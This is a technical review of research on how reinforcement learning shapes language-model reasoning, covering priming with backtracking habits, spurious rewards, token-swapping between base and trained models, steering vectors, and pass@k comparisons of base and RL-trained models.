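The difference existed before RL. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the habits in the base models' output, and found all four substantially more often in Qwen-2.5-3B than in Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen-2.5-3B also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size but still rarely backtracked. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, and pretraining data is a more likely source. This is good evidence that RL on Qwen amplified existing habits, though we can't infer from it how often they occurred in DeepSeek's much larger base model.

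### Giving a model the habits before RL

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small set of example solutions before RL, a step they call priming. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one set that showed all four habits and others that showed backtracking alone or with one other habit. Llama improved substantially under RL after priming with any of these sets, and with the best of them it matched or exceeded Qwen.

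When a model was primed with examples of all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But when the examples paired subgoal setting or backward chaining with backtracking alone, that habit persisted. Whether RL keeps a habit seems to depend on what else the model does, as one would expect from an update that compares rollouts with each other.

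The researchers then primed Llama only with examples that showed habits such as checking and backtracking but reached wrong answers. After RL, it performed as well as Llama primed with correct solutions, because priming only has to make the habits appear in the rollouts for RL to reinforce them.

Two control sets contained no reasoning. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real examples. Llama stayed at about 30–35% with both, so extra length was not enough. Priming with empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits it had started with.

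Placeholder text lacks arithmetic as well as the four habits, so the comparison doesn't show that Llama needed these habits in particular rather than some kind of real working. The wrong-answer examples don't show this either, because they still contain a model's search for Countdown solutions.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether pretraining on text rich in backtracking and verification helps a model improve during RL. They searched 200,000 documents from two mathematical pretraining collections and found that these habits were infrequent even there. From one collection, OpenWebMath, they made one set of documents rich in the habits and another with almost none. The larger Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets in the same format of question, thought and answer. Llama then continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one of the sets before RL on Countdown. The version trained on the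 habit-rich set matched Qwen, while the control version improved only a little. Both sets contained worked mathematics, and neither consisted of Countdown solutions. Documents with a lot of backtracking may also differ in other ways, such as having harder problems, but this is the paper's best evidence that the habits themselves matter. The experiment covers only one game, in which trial and error is an obvious method.

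A model can also produce the examples itself. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to solve school-level word problems with different methods from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backward or splitting a problem into simpler ones. They kept up to 64 correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned the model on them before running GRPO. Compared with RL alone, this raised pass@64 by 2.85 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 5.7 points on the 2024 AIME. The model could already use these methods when a prompt described them and gave examples. Fine-tuning made it more likely to use them without such a prompt, so RL could select among them.

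### Watching RL pick from a known mixture

Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining data, so nobody outside Alibaba can trace its habits to their source. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, on public data. Alongside general mathematical text, they included up to three collections of solved problems:

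| Collection | Size | Form of the solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | short Python programs |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | code in a different style |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | ordinary prose |

Each collection has a recognisable format, so the researchers could tell which one a response resembled. They then ran RL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

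A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections at first mixed their formats. Within one pass through the RL questions, it was writing almost entirely in TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end, a sign that its answers had become less varied. With a stronger KL penalty, the model still wrote some solutions in prose and reached similar final accuracy.

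RL usually converged on the format that had the highest accuracy beforehand, even if another was more common. One model started with 62% of its responses in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet converged on TinyGSM's. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, RL converged on that format instead, and overall accuracy fell, although the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. Accuracy can't fall under the equations of Chen and colleagues, so something the equations leave out must have mattered, such as sampling noise or the difference between training and test questions.

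The 1-billion-parameter model is a second exception. After pretraining on the same three collections, it converged on prose, which was initially its least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If its prose solutions improved quickly during RL, their starting accuracy would be a poor predictor of which format becomes dominant, and the assumption of fixed success rates would again be wrong.

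RL also changed responses within a single format. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM increasingly copied the question into the opening comment of each program and settled on one style of quotation mark. The choice of quotation mark is unlikely to have helped with the arithmetic, but accuracy also improved. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the improvement carried over to harder problems. The model pretrained on all three collections rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500 after RL on GSM8K alone, so RL did more than select a format for the easy questions. Whether such gains amount to abilities that the base model lacked is a separate dispute, which *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) addresses.

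### Random and wrong rewards

If RL mostly amplifies existing habits, a poor reward might sometimes amplify useful ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, with increasingly uninformative rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before RL.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
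| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before RL | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model commonly gave | 24.1 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |

Most of these rewards carry some information, because a response has to reach a definite answer to match even a wrong label. The coin-flip reward carries none, so by the covariance formula it should neither reinforce nor suppress any feature on average.

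The results depended heavily on the model family. Rewards for wrong answers also helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but spurious rewards made little difference to most Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Both OLMo models improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic task.

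The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not settle how random rewards produce their effect. In the revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which can amplify behaviour that was already highly probable. Suppose the clip blocks further change once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.08, so the clip never blocks an upward push. The token can fall by 20%, to 0.72, so the clip can block downward pushes. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both limits, at 0.024 and 0.016. Random pushes up and down therefore no longer cancel for tokens that the model already strongly favours, and the probabilities of those tokens tend to rise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes updates under random rewards as mainly changing entropy, which is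 how spread out the model's probabilities are over possible next tokens. Such a change helps only if the behaviour it makes more likely is good.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL strongly favoured writing Python code as part of the reasoning, though the model had no way to run it. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. It appeared in 65% of responses before RL and in about 90% or more afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on their paper, concludes that much of RLVR's effect on these models is to make them use code reasoning more.

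The published figures only partly support that conclusion. If accuracy with and without code had each stayed the same, raising the share of responses with code from 65% to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, and using code every time would have lifted it to 60.9%. Random rewards raised it to 70.8%, so more frequent code use explains at most about half of the gain, unless responses with code also became more accurate. Responses with code may also have been more accurate because the questions were easier, not because code helped. Accuracy did rise when the researchers deliberately increased code reasoning through prompts or rewards, so the habit probably helps this model, but it isn't useful on every task. On logic puzzles, *Mirage or Method?* found that rewarding correct answers made Qwen2.5-7B write code less often, while random and format rewards had no significant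 effect on how often it wrote code.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions in pretraining, and RL made it more likely to repeat the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that such contamination makes RL results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and describes the change inside the network as a switch from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. It treats questions that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked, which would also include any that the model had learned to solve. The AIME results fit contamination better. On the 2024 problems, random and wrong-answer rewards both raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5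 points. The AIME is a short test, though, so differences of a few points may be noise.

The starting score may also understate what the model can do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat ordinary prompting with worked examples, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the researchers who ran the original experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt, close to the gain from random rewards. Much of the apparent learning was probably the model recovering performance that its default way of answering had hidden.

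### When weak supervision is enough

Random rewards are an extreme case. A developer is more likely to have few training problems, unreliable answer keys or no answer keys. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested all three conditions on Qwen and Llama models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, using math and science problems and graph puzzles.

Trained on only eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach 99% of its maximum training reward, gaining 29.7 points on MATH-500 over those steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama's quick rise in reward was a sign that it had largely memorised the eight answers.

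The researchers then replaced part of a larger answer key with wrong answers that the model itself often gave. Most models coped well when up to 30% of the key was wrong. In mathematics and science, Qwen kept its gains with up to 70% wrong, while Llama got worse at 50% and above. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate however many answers were wrong, so it was fitting wrong answers almost as easily as right ones. Without any answer key, rewarding the majority answer helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models. Rewarding the model's own certainty eventually made performance collapse in every setting.

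Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so lack of variety doesn't explain its failures. Rahman and colleagues point to faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the answer. They used a language model to judge this, and in mathematics the steps behind Llama's correct answers supported them much less than Qwen's did. But in science and graph puzzles, faithfulness alone did not separate the models, and the researchers had to measure variety among faithful responses only. That combined measure fits their results but needs testing on new models.

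Their account of training speed has a similar problem. They class Qwen as learning graph puzzles quickly but poorly, yet it took 150 steps to reach its maximum, close to the 161 and 170 steps of a Qwen model they class as slow. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles also raised its MATH-500 score by 21.0 points, about as much as random rewards did in the earlier study. Graph puzzles can't have taught it much competition mathematics, so the training seems to have brought out the same hidden performance.

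Their intervention gives stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on answers to 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only. Only the model trained on full reasoning improved in later RL, both on eight problems and with majority-vote rewards. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining before the fine-tuning gave the best results in these two conditions and in a third, where the answer key was 70% wrong. This is consistent with Gandhi and colleagues' claim that a model needs suitable reasoning in its output before RL can select it. It doesn't show that faithfulness was crucial, because full reasoning may also contain checking, backtracking and other features that a final solution lacks.

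### Reasoning towards a stored fact

Checking and backtracking suit problems that a model can work out, but reasoning also helps a model recall facts stored in its weights. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B correctly answered 60.1% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA when it could reason first, and 45.2% when it had to answer at once. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score with reasoning to 61.2%. The same words didn't help on mathematics, which suggests that the model's earlier training had left its reasoning about facts less developed than its reasoning about mathematics.

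They then trained the model with RL on TriviaQA, giving a full reward for an exact answer and half for a longer response that contained it. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the original model's successful reasoning.

| Test | Before | Fine-tuned on own successes | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
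| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

An answer counts as right in these scores if the correct phrase appears in the part that another language model extracts as the answer. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that extra gain probably came from learning to answer briefly in the expected form. The gain on SimpleQA, a harder test of facts, was not statistically significant. RL can't directly teach a fact that never appears in a rollout, and the gains on other tests also suggest that the model got better at recalling facts it already had.

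It's less clear what the model learned to do. Its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, far short of R1-Zero's thousands. Ma and Hewitt had hoped to see it move through related ideas, for example by thinking of Australia's major cities before answering Canberra. Instead, it often just named the right answer sooner. The reward made the model recall the right answer more often, but they couldn't recognise a strategy in the text.

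## Where in the response and in the network the change lies

A trained model and its base model share a vocabulary and a network structure, so researchers can compare them more closely even when the reasoning text shows no recognisable new strategy. They can give both models the same text and compare their next-token probabilities, move tokens from one model's output into the other's, or compare the weights directly.

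### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics, with no SFT beforehand. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, its accuracy rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then had the base model and the trained model write answers together, one token at a time:

1. Both models read the text so far and compute probabilities for the next token.
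2. The software compares the tokens that the two models rank first.
3. If these first choices differ, the software takes the trained model's. If they agree, it samples a token from the base model as usual.
4. It appends the token to the text that both models read, and starts again.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.44%, which is 90.5% of the way from the base model's accuracy to the RL model's. With only 120 problems, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 77% to 109%. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the same procedure recovered 88.6% of the gain from RL for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

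| How the model wrote its answers | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems | Share of RL gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models differ | 14.74% | 51% |
| Trained model's first choice wherever the two models differ | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

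The joint responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model's 4 percent share came to about 250 tokens in each. The trained model also had to run at every step, because finding a disagreement requires both models' probabilities. The procedure shows where in the text the gain arises, but it doesn't provide a way to get that gain without training.

### How a few tokens redirect a response

A borrowed token stays in the text from which the base model generates everything that follows. One of the AIME problems asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 pairs. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, and in two of them it answered 118, the sum of the two families, which counts the shared pair (0, 0) twice.

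In one joint response, the text had also reached 118. The base model's first choice for the next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The response continued with a check for overlap between the two families. Since (0, 0) belongs to both, it ended with the right answer, 117. The base model wrote most of that check, so it was able to do one, but it had not begun one in any of its own attempts.

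Small shifts can also compound. Suppose a solution requires ten correct choices, and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would get all ten right about 11% of the time. If training raises the rate for each choice to 85%, the model would get all ten right about 20% of the time.

A well-placed "Wait" doesn't guarantee a good check. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the word led the joint response to correctly question whether the diagonals must lie along the coordinate axes, but the response kept that assumption and gave a wrong answer. Neither model solved this problem in 16 attempts.

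### The opening word

All 1,920 joint responses on the AIME began with "Alright", which the trained model uses to open its answers. Forcing only that first word and letting the base model write the rest recovered 35% of the gain.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Forcing "Alright, I" gave an accuracy of 11.61%, which recovered only 17% of the gain, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Part of the effect may have little to do with reasoning. In 43% of the joint responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat format instead of starting a solution.

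The later borrowed tokens added 5.2 percentage points to the gain from the same opening, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.6. Using the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement added 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choices rather than from less random sampling. The shares for the opening and the later tokens add up to 90.5% because Zhang and colleagues measured the later tokens with the opening already in place. Without the opening, those tokens might contribute more or less. Recovery shares from separate interventions can overlap, so adding them up doesn't divide the RL gain into parts.

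### Sharpening and fixed rules

If RL only made the base model's likely responses even likelier, sharpening its probabilities should give the same gain without training. Karan and Du proposed a way to do this in 2025, called power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

Zhang and colleagues used α = 4, which makes a response that was twice as probable as another 16 times as probable. Software can't list every possible response, so it repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and accepts or rejects each rewrite according to the sharpened probabilities.

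On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0% with and without power sampling. On the 2025 problems, power sampling raised accuracy from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the base model's most likely next token gave 13.3%. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, so this sampler may handle long responses badly. These results are evidence against using power sampling as a substitute for RL under an 8,192-token limit, but other ways of sharpening might do better.

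Adding one of the trained model's visible habits to the base model did not reproduce the trained model's gain. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" each time the base model began a new section straight after a formula, its accuracy fell to 4.48%. When they inserted it wherever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, accuracy was 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

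These rules insert the word whether or not the reasoning needs a check. They also leave out most of what the trained model contributes. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful joint responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Openings, pauses and the prefix "Re", as in "Re-examining", made up only 2.6% of the borrowed tokens that changed the text. About three quarters of these tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The researchers tested only fixed rules, so a learned rule that responded to the content might still work.

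Borrowing tokens also preserved more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the joint method solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Randomly choosing one of the two models to write each whole response, in proportions that matched the joint method's single-attempt accuracy, solved 61.5%. The extra coverage therefore came from combining the models within a response, although each joint attempt takes more compute. The base model alone solved 61.6%, which was not statistically significantly different from the joint method's result.

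### Where the base model is undecided

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They compared it with two RL-trained versions, one trained with DAPO and the other, called SimpleRL, with GRPO. At each position in a trained model's responses, they measured how much its next-token probabilities differed from the original model's. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

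Any two competent models would agree at many positions because much mathematical text is predictable. This can't fully explain how often the DAPO version agrees with the base model, since a version trained by SFT differed from the base model at far more positions.

They also swapped tokens between the base and RL-trained models in both directions. On the 2024 AIME, replacing an average of 38 tokens per response with SimpleRL's choices raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to about 25%, which matches SimpleRL. Putting 29 of the base model's tokens into SimpleRL's responses lowered its accuracy to 8%. With the stronger DAPO model, it took 280 tokens to raise the base model to 44% and 173 to undo the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of substitutions grew, which suggests that the improvement comes from many useful choices spread over the response rather than a single decisive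 one.

RL mostly promotes tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions where the RL and base models' predictions differed substantially, the DAPO model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, and the SimpleRL model's was more than 90% of the time. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare promotions may still matter.

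Many of the changes occur where the base model is uncertain. A standard measure of that uncertainty is the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token is certain, and about 1.1 when three tokens are equally likely. Tokens with high entropy often mark a fork where the response could continue in different ways. As Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, summarise the work of Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, RL restricted to these high-entropy tokens does as well as RL on all of them.

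The equation of Chen and colleagues for reasoning patterns suggests why. Apply it to one position with two candidate tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, that lead to right answers at rates s₁ and s₂. The push on the first token's score is

$$p\,\big(s_1 - [p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_2]\big) = p(1-p)(s_1 - s_2)$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. For the same difference in success between the tokens, the update is about 25 times as strong when they are equally likely. The probability of a nearly certain token changes little because the rollouts contain few alternatives to compare it with. This is only a rough guide to a real network, in which all positions share the same weights.

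Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also changed some low-entropy predictions, where the base model had been confident, while SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated at high-entropy positions. DAPO lets probabilities rise further in one update and doesn't penalize divergence from the starting model.

### Training only at the forks

Akgül and colleagues also swapped tokens, but their main result is weaker evidence than they suggest. Their base model always wrote its most likely token, and they replaced that token wherever the trained model's most likely token was different. Apart from a tiny share of positions their rule left out, this must reproduce the response the trained model gives when it always writes its most likely token. The exact match in accuracy they report therefore follows from the test's design. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the base model still samples wherever the two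 models' most likely tokens agree, so the design did not determine the result.

A second, more informative test used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model for one of four model pairs, came close for another, and clearly improved on the base model for the other two. So the base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where to intervene, but the trained model still supplied the right token.

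Their training method, ReasonMaxxer, is meant to learn those choices without a trained model. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 problems, and the researchers keep 50 problems that have both right and wrong answers. At high-entropy positions, training makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. Everywhere else, a penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values.

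On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 58.6% to 70.6% for about $5 of computing. Two publicly released RL versions of the same model scored 65.6% and 73.2%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B on right answers alone, it reached 39.8%, compared with 50.2% when wrong answers counted too.

Akgül and colleagues call the method RL-free, but it weights each of the model's own attempts by the same kind of group-relative advantage as GRPO. It differs from GRPO mainly in that it collects the attempts once, before training, and trains on selected tokens. The results are better evidence that a small amount of RL-like training can achieve a lot than that reward-based learning is unnecessary.

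The comparison with full RL is also doubtful, especially for the largest model. Akgül and colleagues measured 64.6% on MATH-500 for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, an openly released RL model, and 63.6% for their own method. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) measured 95.8% for the same RL model. The two teams' figures for its base model, 54.8% and 61.1%, were much closer. The teams used different prompts and grading methods, and matching a score of 64.6% doesn't show that Akgül and colleagues' method performs as well as the RL model can.

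### How much of the network changes

A change at few positions in the text could still require changes throughout the network. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared weights and found that RL leaves some unchanged, even when training allows every weight to change. Meng and colleagues describe the result as effective updates concentrated in relatively small subnetworks.

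A count of unchanged weights depends partly on numerical precision and may include some weights that moved slightly. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a smaller change can disappear when the software rounds the weight for storage. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth. A weight near 0.02 that moves by about that much per step needs roughly 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

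Akgül and colleagues looked for a small addition to the base model that reproduces the effect of RL. They used LoRA adapters, which leave a weight matrix fixed and add the product of two much thinner matrices to it. They trained the adapters to match an RL model's token probabilities on its responses to 100 problems. Adapters with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model matched the RL model's accuracy for all four pairs of base and RL models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter with 0.04% as many parameters scored 48.2%, compared with 49.2% for the RL model.

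This shows that a simple change is enough to reproduce the accuracy when there is a trained model to imitate, though RL itself may have made a different change. It doesn't confirm that RL changes few weights, because the product of two thin matrices usually alters every entry of the matrix it is added to.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

To connect these changes to reasoning strategies, researchers study activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Steering adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the activations while the model writes, which can make a particular behaviour more likely. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting such vectors changes how often DeepSeek's R1-Distill models backtrack and how much uncertainty they express. These models were trained with SFT on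 R1's responses, so the result shows that a vector can control these habits, but not how RL produces them.

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether steering could make a base model reason like its trained counterpart. In the version of their paper revised for a 2026 conference, they grouped the sentences in a reasoning model's output by their activations, without choosing the categories in advance, and got 5 to 15 categories per model. For each category, they then trained a vector to add to the base model's activations so that the base model was more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.

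During the test, the base model writes the response while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where their next-token predictions differ, the software uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the category and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model then produces the token itself, whereas in the token-swapping experiments the trained model supplied it.

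Steering 5–12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap for four RL-trained models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, on average over three sets of mathematics problems. For four R1-Distill models, steering recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning adds or changes mechanisms.

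The control tests show that the choice of category matters. In two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but picking categories at random recovered only 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size left the model less accurate than the unsteered base model.

The 76% average combines different results for smaller and larger models. On the two sets of harder problems, steering recovered 83–107% of the gap for the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but only 49–60% for those with 7 and 32 billion. About half of what RL added to the larger models on these problems remains unexplained. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for the R1-Distill models is ambiguous, because their method of finding vectors may work less well for SFT.

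The claim that the mechanisms already exist in the base model is harder to establish than the claim about timing. The researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so the vectors may carry some information that RL added. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took vectors directly from activations instead. A vector from the base model reliably triggered backtracking in the reasoning model, but neither that vector nor one from the reasoning model triggered backtracking in the base model. The base model apparently represents something related to backtracking without using it to backtrack. If so, training has to build or strengthen the link between the representation and the behaviour, not just teach the model when to use a skill it already has.

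Zhang and colleagues propose testing the timing claim more directly by borrowing only reflective tokens such as "Wait", at the positions where the trained model would write them, and comparing the result with that of a fixed rule that inserts them equally often. This test would also be worth running outside mathematics and on models with more than 32 billion parameters, since nearly all of these accuracy tests used mathematics problems and none used a model above that size.

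## Whether training creates strategies the base model lacked

Steering and token-swapping both use information from the trained model to help the base model. A simpler comparison gives the base model more attempts instead. If it can eventually solve every problem that the trained model solves, RL may only have made existing solutions more frequent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other researchers had trained with RL on mathematics. Both got the same prompt, no worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions,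 the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in questions about images.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
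| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, accuracy on new problems had more than doubled while pass@256 had hardly moved. The clear loss came later.

The problems solved before and after RL overlapped heavily. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. By contrast, a Qwen model trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's responses solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

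Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained one. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's responses to two AIME problems were about as predictable to the base model as the more likely of the base model's own responses. But a few very unlikely tokens can barely change an average. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives five of them a probability of 1% each. The perplexity is only 2.3% higher than if those five were certain, but the whole response is ten billion times less likely. Because RL changes relatively few tokens, this test is weak at detecting the kind of change RL makes.

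### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test, and a trained model has a 50% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 8 | 8% | 60% |
| 64 | 47% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The curves cross at 92 attempts. GRPO can plausibly produce this kind of trade-off. It learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, so training on other questions can make the base model's rare successes on such questions even rarer.

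"Never" is a simplification here. If the trained model had a 0.1% chance on each of the remaining problems, its score at 256 attempts would be 69% and would keep rising with more attempts. A crossing shows that solutions have become rarer on some problems but can't show that they have disappeared.

### Lucky answers

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses has a 64% chance of including the right one, so lucky guesses can raise pass@k when k is large.

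Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as it had for Yue and colleagues. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on MATH-500 and on the easier AMC23 competition, where the base model soon found valid solutions too. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement.

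Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. This is an example of the feature-level update, where the feature is correct reasoning. The proof establishes the direction of the update but not whether the reasoning is new to the model.

Their measurement depends on an 8-billion-parameter language model that judged each response several times. The researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. The judge had to reject incomplete as well as wrong reasoning, so a base model's response could fail for skipping steps even if its method was sound. Some of the gap may reflect how fully each model writes out its work.

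Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of guessing, so they read the correct responses to the hardest problems that the 7-billion-parameter models solved. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, the base model gave at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

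Validity is hard to judge even by hand. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct answers. One gives the right answer to a counting problem, 73, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, like those in rollout 4 of the 17 × 24 example. The method in the response's final attempt is sound, so careful readers could disagree about whether the response counts as valid.

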